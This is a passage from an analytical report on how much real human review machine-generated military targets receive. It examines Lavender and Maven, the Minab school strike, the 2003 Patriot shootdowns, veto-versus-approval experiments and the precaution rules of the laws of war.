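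Training may have made the cadets harder to mislead, since West Point teaches all of them about AI and military decisions. But Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so the experiment cannot show whether training made the difference. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. The army had selected the cadets, and they all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. In the regression, being a cadet predicted fewer errors, but neither AI background nor practice accuracy did.

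Cadets also paid more attention to what they knew about the particular adviser. By the paper's lower count, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The young public barely distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Both kinds of adviser were right only half the time in this experiment, so the cadets could not judge accuracy from the description. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in ordinary life. But an officer could likewise trust targeting software too much because it had passed extensive tests on military lorries in open desert, when it was now labelling farm trucks in a village.

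## How have people reviewed machine-generated targets in war?

The Israeli military in Gaza and the American military in Iran have both used software to propose targets, and in both wars people formally approved the attacks. That suggests control level 2 or 3, depending on whether officers chose from a list or approved one target at a time. It is harder to find out how much they checked the targets, because the evidence from Israel comes mostly from anonymous intelligence officers, and the Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the worst known American mistake, the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

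### Lavender and the 20 seconds

Israel has used a program called Lavender to pick out people in Gaza who may belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and another called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings as targets. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article for the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, described the first program from interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

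According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. One source spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was male, and called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp".

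At that speed, ten people could review all 37,000 names in under three eight-hour days, but they would miss most of the mistakes. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name. Many of these people are men, so checking the target's sex would not reveal the error. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly listed, though nobody outside the military knows how many of them Israel attacked.

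The military disputes this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said the output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. In its reply to Abraham, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Such a rule may well have existed, but a written rule is weak evidence of what officers did during the few weeks of the war that Abraham's sources described.

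Some of the evidence comes from published statements rather than anonymous sources. In 2021, the man Abraham identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published a book under a pen name. In it, he complained of a human "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in a 2023 interview that a system of this kind had produced 100 targets per day in an earlier war, compared with about 50 per year previously. These statements show that the military wanted speed, but they do not show how officers reviewed the names.

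The figure of 37,000, the error rate, the sweeping approval and the 20 seconds all come from Abraham's sources. The 20 seconds is the least secure because it is one person's estimate of their own work. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who also spoke of checks lasting "just a few seconds", but B. could be the same officer. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its interviews with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation either.

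In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin (2024), they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They offer no evidence of their own about how long a review took. Both accounts could be true, because an officer whose commanders have already accepted an error rate has little reason to spend longer on each name.

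### An error rate chosen in advance

Formally, Lavender seems to fit control level 3, because the program nominated a person and nothing happened until an officer approved. If the military's description is right and analysts used it only to look up and compare intelligence, a human may have selected the targets, which would be closer to control level 1. If Abraham's sources are right, the approvals removed so few names that the result was close to control level 5, although an officer could still refuse.

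All three placements leave out the decision about the error rate, because each level of Sharkey's scale describes how someone decides about a single target. Lavender gave people a score, and someone had to decide how high a score made a person a target. A lower threshold would add names to the list, and probably mistakes. Before any officer looked at a particular name, the commanders who approved the list after seeing the sample had accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong. This human decision may have affected more people than any other in the process.

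Marking a person was a separate step from attacking them. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family. Someone also had to choose a weapon and decide how many bystanders it was acceptable to kill. An officer who spent 20 seconds checking identity might have spent longer on one of these steps, but reports that give a single review time do not show whether this happened.

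Less is known about how people reviewed Gospel's proposals. According to The Conversation, +972 reported that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". The Israeli military said in 2023 that it aimed for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. That would be a real safeguard only if the person identified the building before seeing the recommendation.

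### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that staff plan strikes in it by clicking and dragging, and that it can suggest targets and help rank ways to hit them. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents for it.

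The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Using Maven this way would be control level 2, and its ranked list is the kind that worries Sharkey most.

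But many of the targets did not come from Maven. The military had spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran, and Albergotti's sources said that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. If a naval base had been on a list for years, the software may only have raised its priority and matched it with a missile. The same operation could therefore include targets at control levels 1, 2 and 3. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported, so outsiders cannot tell how many targets were at each level.

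The pace of strikes is better documented. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, ten times as many as had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

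### Minutes per target

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long people could have spent on each target:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each reviewer works per day) ÷ targets per day

The US military has not said how many people reviewed targets, so the number of reviewers below is an assumption, as is a ten-hour working day (600 minutes) spent only on review. Twenty reviewers is a reasonable starting guess because Kahn and colleagues report that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

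| Targets per day | 10 reviewers (assumed) | 20 reviewers (assumed) | 100 reviewers (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 400 (middle of the later range) | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 150 minutes |

If two people had to check every target separately, each would have half as long. A single commander who approved all 1,000 targets on the first day without sleeping would have had 86 seconds per target.

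Figures from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, lead to a similar result. He said that preparing 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, Rudaw reported. If the analysts worked 40-hour weeks, they spent between 52 and 104 hours on each target. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would spend about ten minutes on each. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the person in 2026 may have reused much of the earlier work, but the drop in time per target is large even if he exaggerated it several times over.

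Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that this reduced human deliberation to almost nothing. Cooper's remark alone doesn't show that, because software that collects the images and reports on a building in seconds could leave an officer more time to study them. The effect depends on whether commanders use the time saved for checking or for more targets, and the number of strikes suggests that they used much of it for more targets.

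The calculation is also misleading for the first day of the war, because people had prepared many of those targets long before. They might have studied a site for weeks in 2012 and looked at it again briefly in 2026. An average of 12 minutes on the day would then understate the total work, but it would still measure the time spent on the only check that could catch a recent change.

### The school in Minab

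One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths in total. The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Just Security, it gained a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances and a painted sports field between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to set the coordinates without checking them against current images.

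In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who maintained the target list and said that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. They said that for planned targets, military lawyers usually scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If reviewers notice something odd, they can send it for computer-vision analysis, which compares old and new satellite images in detail. The weakness is that the software looks for changes only after a person notices something, and a reviewer who sees only an old label and a recent photograph may not.

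Later reporting suggests that people had received warnings. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites anonymous sources who said that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the targeting databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. If so, the commanders overrode a computer's warning, the reverse of automation bias, but still trusted the label in the same databases.

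Maven's role remains unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If so, Albergotti's early verdict was too simple, but the software did not necessarily cause the mistake. If a database labels a school as a naval base, a program or an officer using it will treat the school as one. The public evidence so far points more strongly to the old data and the ignored warnings than to any error by Maven.

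The UN mission also blamed a failure to check. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the attack without sufficiently verifying intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It also found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, and it classed the strike as a war crime. Press accounts described an outdated label instead, although both accounts could be true. Rona, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), thinks the mission could have argued its case more convincingly.

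The American inquiry could resolve some of this. According to Cohen, an officer from outside Central Command submitted its findings in April, but Central Command had not released them by July, and nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official told Cohen that the inquiry was meant to replace that review and that the delay arose because failures going back years had to be examined. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

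The UN mission condemned another strike from the same day, on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. Rona reports that the mission found this attack disproportionate because the missile used scatters fragments over a wide area. Sharkey's levels would not help to analyse that mistake, because they describe who chooses the target, not who chooses the weapon. Maven is said to help with both, though.

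Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared every target with recent images would remove the weakness in the procedure that Albergotti describes. But someone would still have to act on its warnings, and Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Zhang's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (2026).

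### What a human approval shows

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike the school. He is probably right. If the attack needed a person's approval, it was not at control level 4 or 5, but it could have been at any of the other three.

Even knowing the correct control level would not show how good the review was. People may have put the school on the target list, which would be closest to level 1, but the strike did not meet Sharkey's condition that a commander be able to notice when a target is no longer legitimate. More time alone might not have helped, because a web search or a comparison of two satellite images takes a few minutes, and even the 12 minutes in the table would have been enough for a reviewer who thought to do either.

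Armies could measure the quality of review fairly easily by recording the source of each target, what the reviewer opened before deciding, how long the review took, and how often reviewers rejected a target. If a program is wrong about one name in ten and reviewers reject one in a hundred, they are missing at least nine-tenths of its mistakes. Commanders could also secretly add known civilian sites to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Without such records, a government may be truthful in saying that a human approved every strike even if nobody checked the targets.

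## What can an operator do who has only a veto?

In Gaza and Iran, an attack needed somebody's approval, however brief the check. At control level 4, an attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. The operator can still prevent any single mistake, but anything that delays or distracts them makes an attack more likely to go ahead.

People tend to stay with a default even without time pressure. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of everyday choices and found that people ended up with an option considerably more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The average effect was about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

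Time pressure makes the default matter more. Suppose a program proposes 100 targets, of which ten are wrong, and the operator reaches a decision in time on 80 per cent of both kinds. This operator never rejects a genuine threat but catches only half of the wrong proposals. If every attack needs approval, the weapon attacks four wrong targets, and 18 genuine threats get through because nobody reached them. If the operator has only a veto, no threat gets through, but the weapon attacks six wrong targets. In general:

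extra wrong attacks under a veto = wrong proposals × share the operator does not decide in time

This formula does not depend on the operator's skill at spotting mistakes. An operator who decides every case in time gets the same result with either approval or a veto. One who reaches only 20 per cent of cases allows one wrong attack if each attack needs approval and nine if the operator has only a veto, but requiring approval also lets 72 genuine threats through. These figures are invented and assume that people check equally carefully under both arrangements, which may make the veto look better than it is.

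### Noticing, understanding and acting

To use a veto, the operator first has to notice that the time allowed for it has started. Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display they are watching. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

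Next, the operator has to understand what the machine has detected, what else could look the same, and what the weapon will do if left alone. This takes knowledge gained before the alarm, and also practice, which automation tends to remove. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

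Finally, the operator has to press the correct control, and so overrule a system that has usually been right. An officer with the fifteen-second countdown on the truck might spend four seconds looking up from another screen and one second cancelling, which would leave ten seconds to judge whether an object is a rake or a rifle.

### The Tornado

Cummings's 2006 article presents the Patriot as a case of management by exception in which operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings and Sharkey both misdate these events to 2004, perhaps because investigators published their findings that year.

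The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile heading straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. They then fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

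According to the British inquiry, which had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns and had read the official reports. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time until the supposed missile would have struck and the time the crew took, but neither source explains the difference.

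The operating mode is also uncertain. The British summary does not name it, but it describes a crew that decided to engage and launched. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports the same conclusion from US Central Command. Both accounts suggest approval at control level 3 rather than a veto. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". The automatic setting may have covered only ballistic missiles, so that the crew still had to decide whether to engage an anti-radiation missile.

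If the crew did launch the missile themselves, their mistake was choosing to fire, rather than failing to use a veto. They could have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as the aircraft's path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

They also had little with which to correct the computer. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault that its crew did not know about. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had never loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit and could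 not see the wider picture of the airspace. (The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that the weapon chose its targets.)

### The F/A-18

The second shootdown fits control level 4 better, though not in the way Cummings's description suggests. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone readied a launcher. In effect, they added an approval requirement to a system designed for a veto.

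On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because of that setting, the first available launcher fired. The Patriot destroyed an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

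News reports of Central Command's investigation summary differ on what the command centre ordered. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which seems to contradict Hawley's version. In the passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is much closer to his version. An order to make ready and an order to fire had the same effect that night, and the difference could easily get lost in a summary.

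The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command found that two batteries had each mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. In that later account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, turned on its own seeker and found the jet. Either way, the second battery's report made everyone more confident. If interference was the cause, that confidence was misplaced, because two radars affected by the same interference do not provide independent evidence.

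A longer countdown might not have helped the director, who did not realise that he had started one. He could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers this criticism hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

In the first case, a crew apparently approved a false identification. In the second, a commander unknowingly removed the only barrier to firing. The ten-second veto therefore describes both cases poorly. A better veto would have needed a display that made the mode obvious and an order that could not be mistaken for preparation.

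### Why the false alarms were predictable

During the 30 days of major combat, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to one. If the system had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by American batteries (18 per cent) were against friendly aircraft.

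To judge an alarm, an operator needs to know what share of alarms are genuine, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. An operator who knows only that the computer is right about 9,999 aircraft in 10,000 will overlook this and think an alarm is almost certainly genuine. The same software's alarms would deserve much more trust during a mass missile attack in otherwise empty skies.

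Patriot's designers borrowed its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers automatic fire reasonable for Safeguard, because few other objects were around at that altitude and a miss would have had enormous consequences. Patriot worked lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

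Tests before the war had shown the Army that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. Hawley had also warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper. After the war, the Army changed its training and added oversight to firing decisions, yet similar friendly-fire incidents kept occurring in a 2006 test of new software and a new command post. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Such a crew would formally have a veto, but its actual control would be close to level 5 on Sharkey's scale.

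### Experiments on consent and exception

Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper (2002) compared approval and veto. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft. They worked manually, by consent (approval) or by exception (a veto). The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the others, and none of them knew which kind they had.

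Management by consent performed clearly better than both alternatives. The experiment therefore supports a preference for approval over a veto, but not Sharkey's further preference for a person working without the computer's proposals. The effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of aircraft and the quality of the advice. The experiment is too small to show how many mistakes a veto would let through in naval use, because it had only a dozen participants, and for about half of them one proposal in twenty was wrong.

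A few years later, researchers at MIT had people manage four simulated armed aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets on schedule. They tested four levels of computer support, the highest being management by exception. Operators at that level showed signs of automation bias, but taking away automatic execution did not by itself produce good supervision. At a lower level, where the computer made explicit recommendations and operators could ask for more time on target, they became fixated on perfecting the schedule.

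Approval can fail for the same reasons as a veto. In a 2001 experiment by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, 30 airline pilots each flew eight simulated descents in which the automation needed their consent before carrying out a change. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the instruction from air traffic control or between the instruction and what the automation proposed to do. Pilots often missed the conflict and consented, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Similarly, the tactical director in Iraq got a launch when he expected only preparation.

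These experiments support requiring the operator's approval where a delay does little harm. They do not show whether air defence should require it, because waiting too long for consent could lead to the deaths of a ship's crew, whereas in the simulations it meant only that an aircraft lost a target.

### Missiles and shells

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers two kilometres in under seven seconds. Guns such as the American Phalanx, a ship's last defence, engage at roughly that range. A sailor who needed five seconds to notice an alarm, judge it and approve would let the missile come 1.5 kilometres closer. If several arrived together, the sailor would have to repeat this for each one. Hawley argues that in such an attack, supervising too closely can do harm by holding the system back. Although he criticises the Patriot, he supports near-autonomous operation against large numbers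 of incoming ballistic missiles.

Requiring approval before firing can leave too little time to stop an attack. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised it. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in Hawley's view the decision took the Patriot out of combat. Fortunately, no more missiles came. Before the restriction, Patriots had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties.

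The risk to bystanders also tends to be lower in close-in defence. An artillery shell has nobody aboard, and few civilian objects fly low and fast at a warship. But defensive weapons vary widely in range. A short-range gun can mostly hit only what is already close, whereas a Patriot can destroy an airliner many kilometres away. Even a short-range gun can endanger friendly aircraft nearby. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice, though both crew members ejected safely.

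For these weapons, most of the useful human control comes before the alarm, when people can take hours to decide and don't have to rely on reflexes. A captain can decide when to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may cover, and whether to switch it off when a helicopter approaches. Planners can keep friendly aircraft away from it. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the Tornado might have taken a different route if the people who wrote the return procedures had considered the Patriots' locations and range.

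Putting a person in charge of each shot does not prevent friendly fire either. In December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down three American aircraft in March 2026 while responding to Iranian drones, though Central Command had not confirmed this at the time. If the report is right, the pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot.

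### Has air defence made a small human role seem normal?

At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that these systems are a precedent, although most debate about autonomous weapons treats them as harmless exceptions. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied failures involving four, among them the Vincennes and the Patriot. They argue that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision and ended up with a role that is minimal but impossibly complex.

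Bode and Watts's larger claim is that decades of building, buying and operating such systems have made a few seconds of supervision seem like enough human control. No government announced this norm, or shared understanding of what is appropriate, but it may undercut the standard that diplomats are trying to negotiate. Bode and Watts would require an operator to understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice. The Tornado's attackers would have failed at least the requirement about knowing the situation.

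Good evidence supports part of this. Hawley reports that American air-defence units have long had to keep "positive human control", but that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and developers and users considered the requirement met by little more than a person's presence at the console. Even Amoroso and Tamburrini, who are critics of autonomous weapons, worded control level 4 in a way that could be stretched to cover MANTIS, a weapon already in service.

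The failures Bode and Watts chose are weaker evidence. Cases picked because they went wrong cannot show how often supervision works, and in three of them people did more than supervise. Captain Rogers turned the firing key on the Vincennes, and crews on the ground fired the missiles that shot down airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Bode and Watts could reply that these crews may have depended too much on a poor radar picture, but that is a different problem from having only a veto.

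The reaction to the 2003 shootdowns also suggests that a reduced human role had not become fully normal. The Air Force took over firing authority, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control. If the reduced role had been fully accepted, officials would probably have fixed the software and left the role alone. Bode and Watts acknowledge some tactical changes but say these never led to a fundamental reassessment of automation in air defence. Hawley's account of the years that followed largely supports that claim.

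It is harder to show that the norm spreads. A government can accept weapons that fire automatically at shells and still reject their use against people. Because Bode and Watts describe the norm as implicit, almost any use of automation can seem to confirm it. A better test would be whether governments cite air defence to justify giving operators only a veto over attacks on people or vehicles, and whether their forces then train and equip those operators better than the Army did before 2003.

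## Which level do the laws of war require?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks, does not mention automation. Its drafters assumed that people would choose the targets. To work out which control level the treaty requires, lawyers have to ask whether anyone could still carry out duties written for human attackers when software does part of the work. Sharkey thinks a veto alone (control level 4) gives the operator too little control. Some lawyers think even a weapon at control level 5 could be lawful in the right place.

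### The duties in the treaty

If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a narrower presumption for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses or schools. If it is unclear whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This presumption does not cover tanks or incoming shells.

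Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and repeats the rule of proportionality. It also requires them to choose the target that endangers civilians least when several offer a similar military advantage.

Article 57 also says that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify who must cancel the attack or to whom this must become apparent. A missile that detected a school bus and steered away could perhaps satisfy the wording.

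When they joined the treaty, Britain and several other states defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including military ones. The strike team in Kabul had eight hours and the crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, so the strike team had to check more. But an army sometimes creates the time pressure itself. If a commander gives an officer fifteen seconds to study a truck that poses no immediate threat, it is hard to argue that a longer look was not feasible.

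### States outside the treaty

The United States, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not parties to the Protocol, so it does not bind either of the armies that used machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran. But customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, generally binds states whatever treaties they have joined. Schmitt and Thurnher hold in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of the Protocol's rules on attacks reflect customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the US Naval War College, so the treaty's supporters are not the only people who hold this view.

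The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also finds parallel rules in customary law, and applies them to civil wars too. Its 2005 study restates the precautions as numbered rules, and *Principle of precautions*, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, matches them to the treaty. Rule 16 covers verification. Rule 19, on cancelling an attack, is slightly weaker than the treaty because it requires attackers only to do everything feasible to cancel.

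The presumption in favour of civilians is less firmly established outside the treaty. The ICRC's study does not list it as a separate numbered rule. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained any such presumption. It reversed this position in a July 2023 revision, instructing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Britain joined the treaty but declared that the presumption applies only in cases of substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops.

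### Does a veto reverse the presumption?

Sharkey objects to control level 4 on legal grounds because it undermines the presumptions that protect civilians. The law requires an attacker who is in doubt to hold fire, but at level 4 the weapon attacks unless the operator objects before the countdown ends, even if the operator is still in doubt.

The opposing reading is that the presumption governs what an attacker must know before attacking, regardless of who acts or what happens if nobody does. A commander may have resolved any doubt before switching the weapon on, for example by confirming that no civilian ships are within its range. The veto is then an extra check on an attack that is already lawful. Conversely, an officer at control level 3 who is unsure about a target but presses "approve" anyway breaches the presumption, even though the system would not have fired without approval.

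The treaty's wording favours this second reading. Articles 50 and 52 set rules for how an attacker classifies a person or an object, and neither mentions how an attack begins. But this reading depends on someone or something having resolved the doubt, and in the case of the truck near the houses it is hard to see who or what did. The commander knew nothing about the truck when the drone took off, and the software may be misclassifying muckrakes as rifles with high confidence.

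Sharkey's argument applies to any use of control level 4 in which the legality of the attack depends on the operator. If the operator is there to catch the software's mistakes, the operator's doubt has to stop the attack, but under a countdown the attack goes ahead unless the operator acts in time. An army could instead argue that the software is good enough to decide alone. If so, the attack would be lawful without an operator, and Sharkey's argument would not apply.

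Training could reduce the problem. An officer instructed to cancel whenever in doubt would apply the presumption correctly, though some real targets would be lost. This would not help an officer who had not noticed the alarm or who, like the tactical director in Iraq, did not know that the system was about to fire.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are poor evidence for Sharkey's legal argument, though, because the airmen who died were combatants. The presumption protects civilians from attack, so it would have applied to an airliner on the same flight path, but it does not protect soldiers from their own allies.

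The laws of war are also unclear about how much doubt should prevent an attack. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonable person in the attacker's position could have believed that the target was a combatant. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise refer to a reasonable attacker. Neither standard is a percentage, so a programmer cannot use either one to set the confidence score required to release a missile.

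Lawyers could dispute whether the error rate reported for Israel's Lavender program, about one name in ten, amounts to doubt about each person. The duty to verify is easier to apply. The army was attacking named people whom it could track to their homes, so it could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each of them.

### Must a human make the judgment?

Schmitt and Thurnher separate the legality of a weapon from the legality of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. Some autonomous weapons might fail that test, but others could attack tanks in a remote desert, or warships far from shipping lanes, without endangering civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher therefore conclude that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that using one is unlawful only when it would break the ordinary rules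 on attacks.

Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature partly because no fully autonomous weapon had yet moved beyond the design stage. Activists now say that drones able to strike independently have already seen limited use in war, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Schmitt and Thurnher's legal argument does not depend on that premise, but it proves less than it may appear to, because a weapon that has a lawful use in an empty desert may not have one in a village.

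Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, questions the assumption that lawful judgment must be human. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that few such soldiers exist, especially in combat. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, reported a descent that their own consoles contradicted.

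Heller's argument is a strong reply to the claim that only a human can distinguish a fighter from a civilian. But human failings do not show that any particular program does better. That has to be tested in the conditions where an army would use the program. Some judgments also need information that a weapon may not have. Whether civilian harm is excessive depends on the attack's military advantage, which can disappear if the enemy surrenders a nearby town while the drone is in the air. A human pilot without radio contact would have the same problem, so the difficulty has more to do with communication than with whether a human makes the decision.

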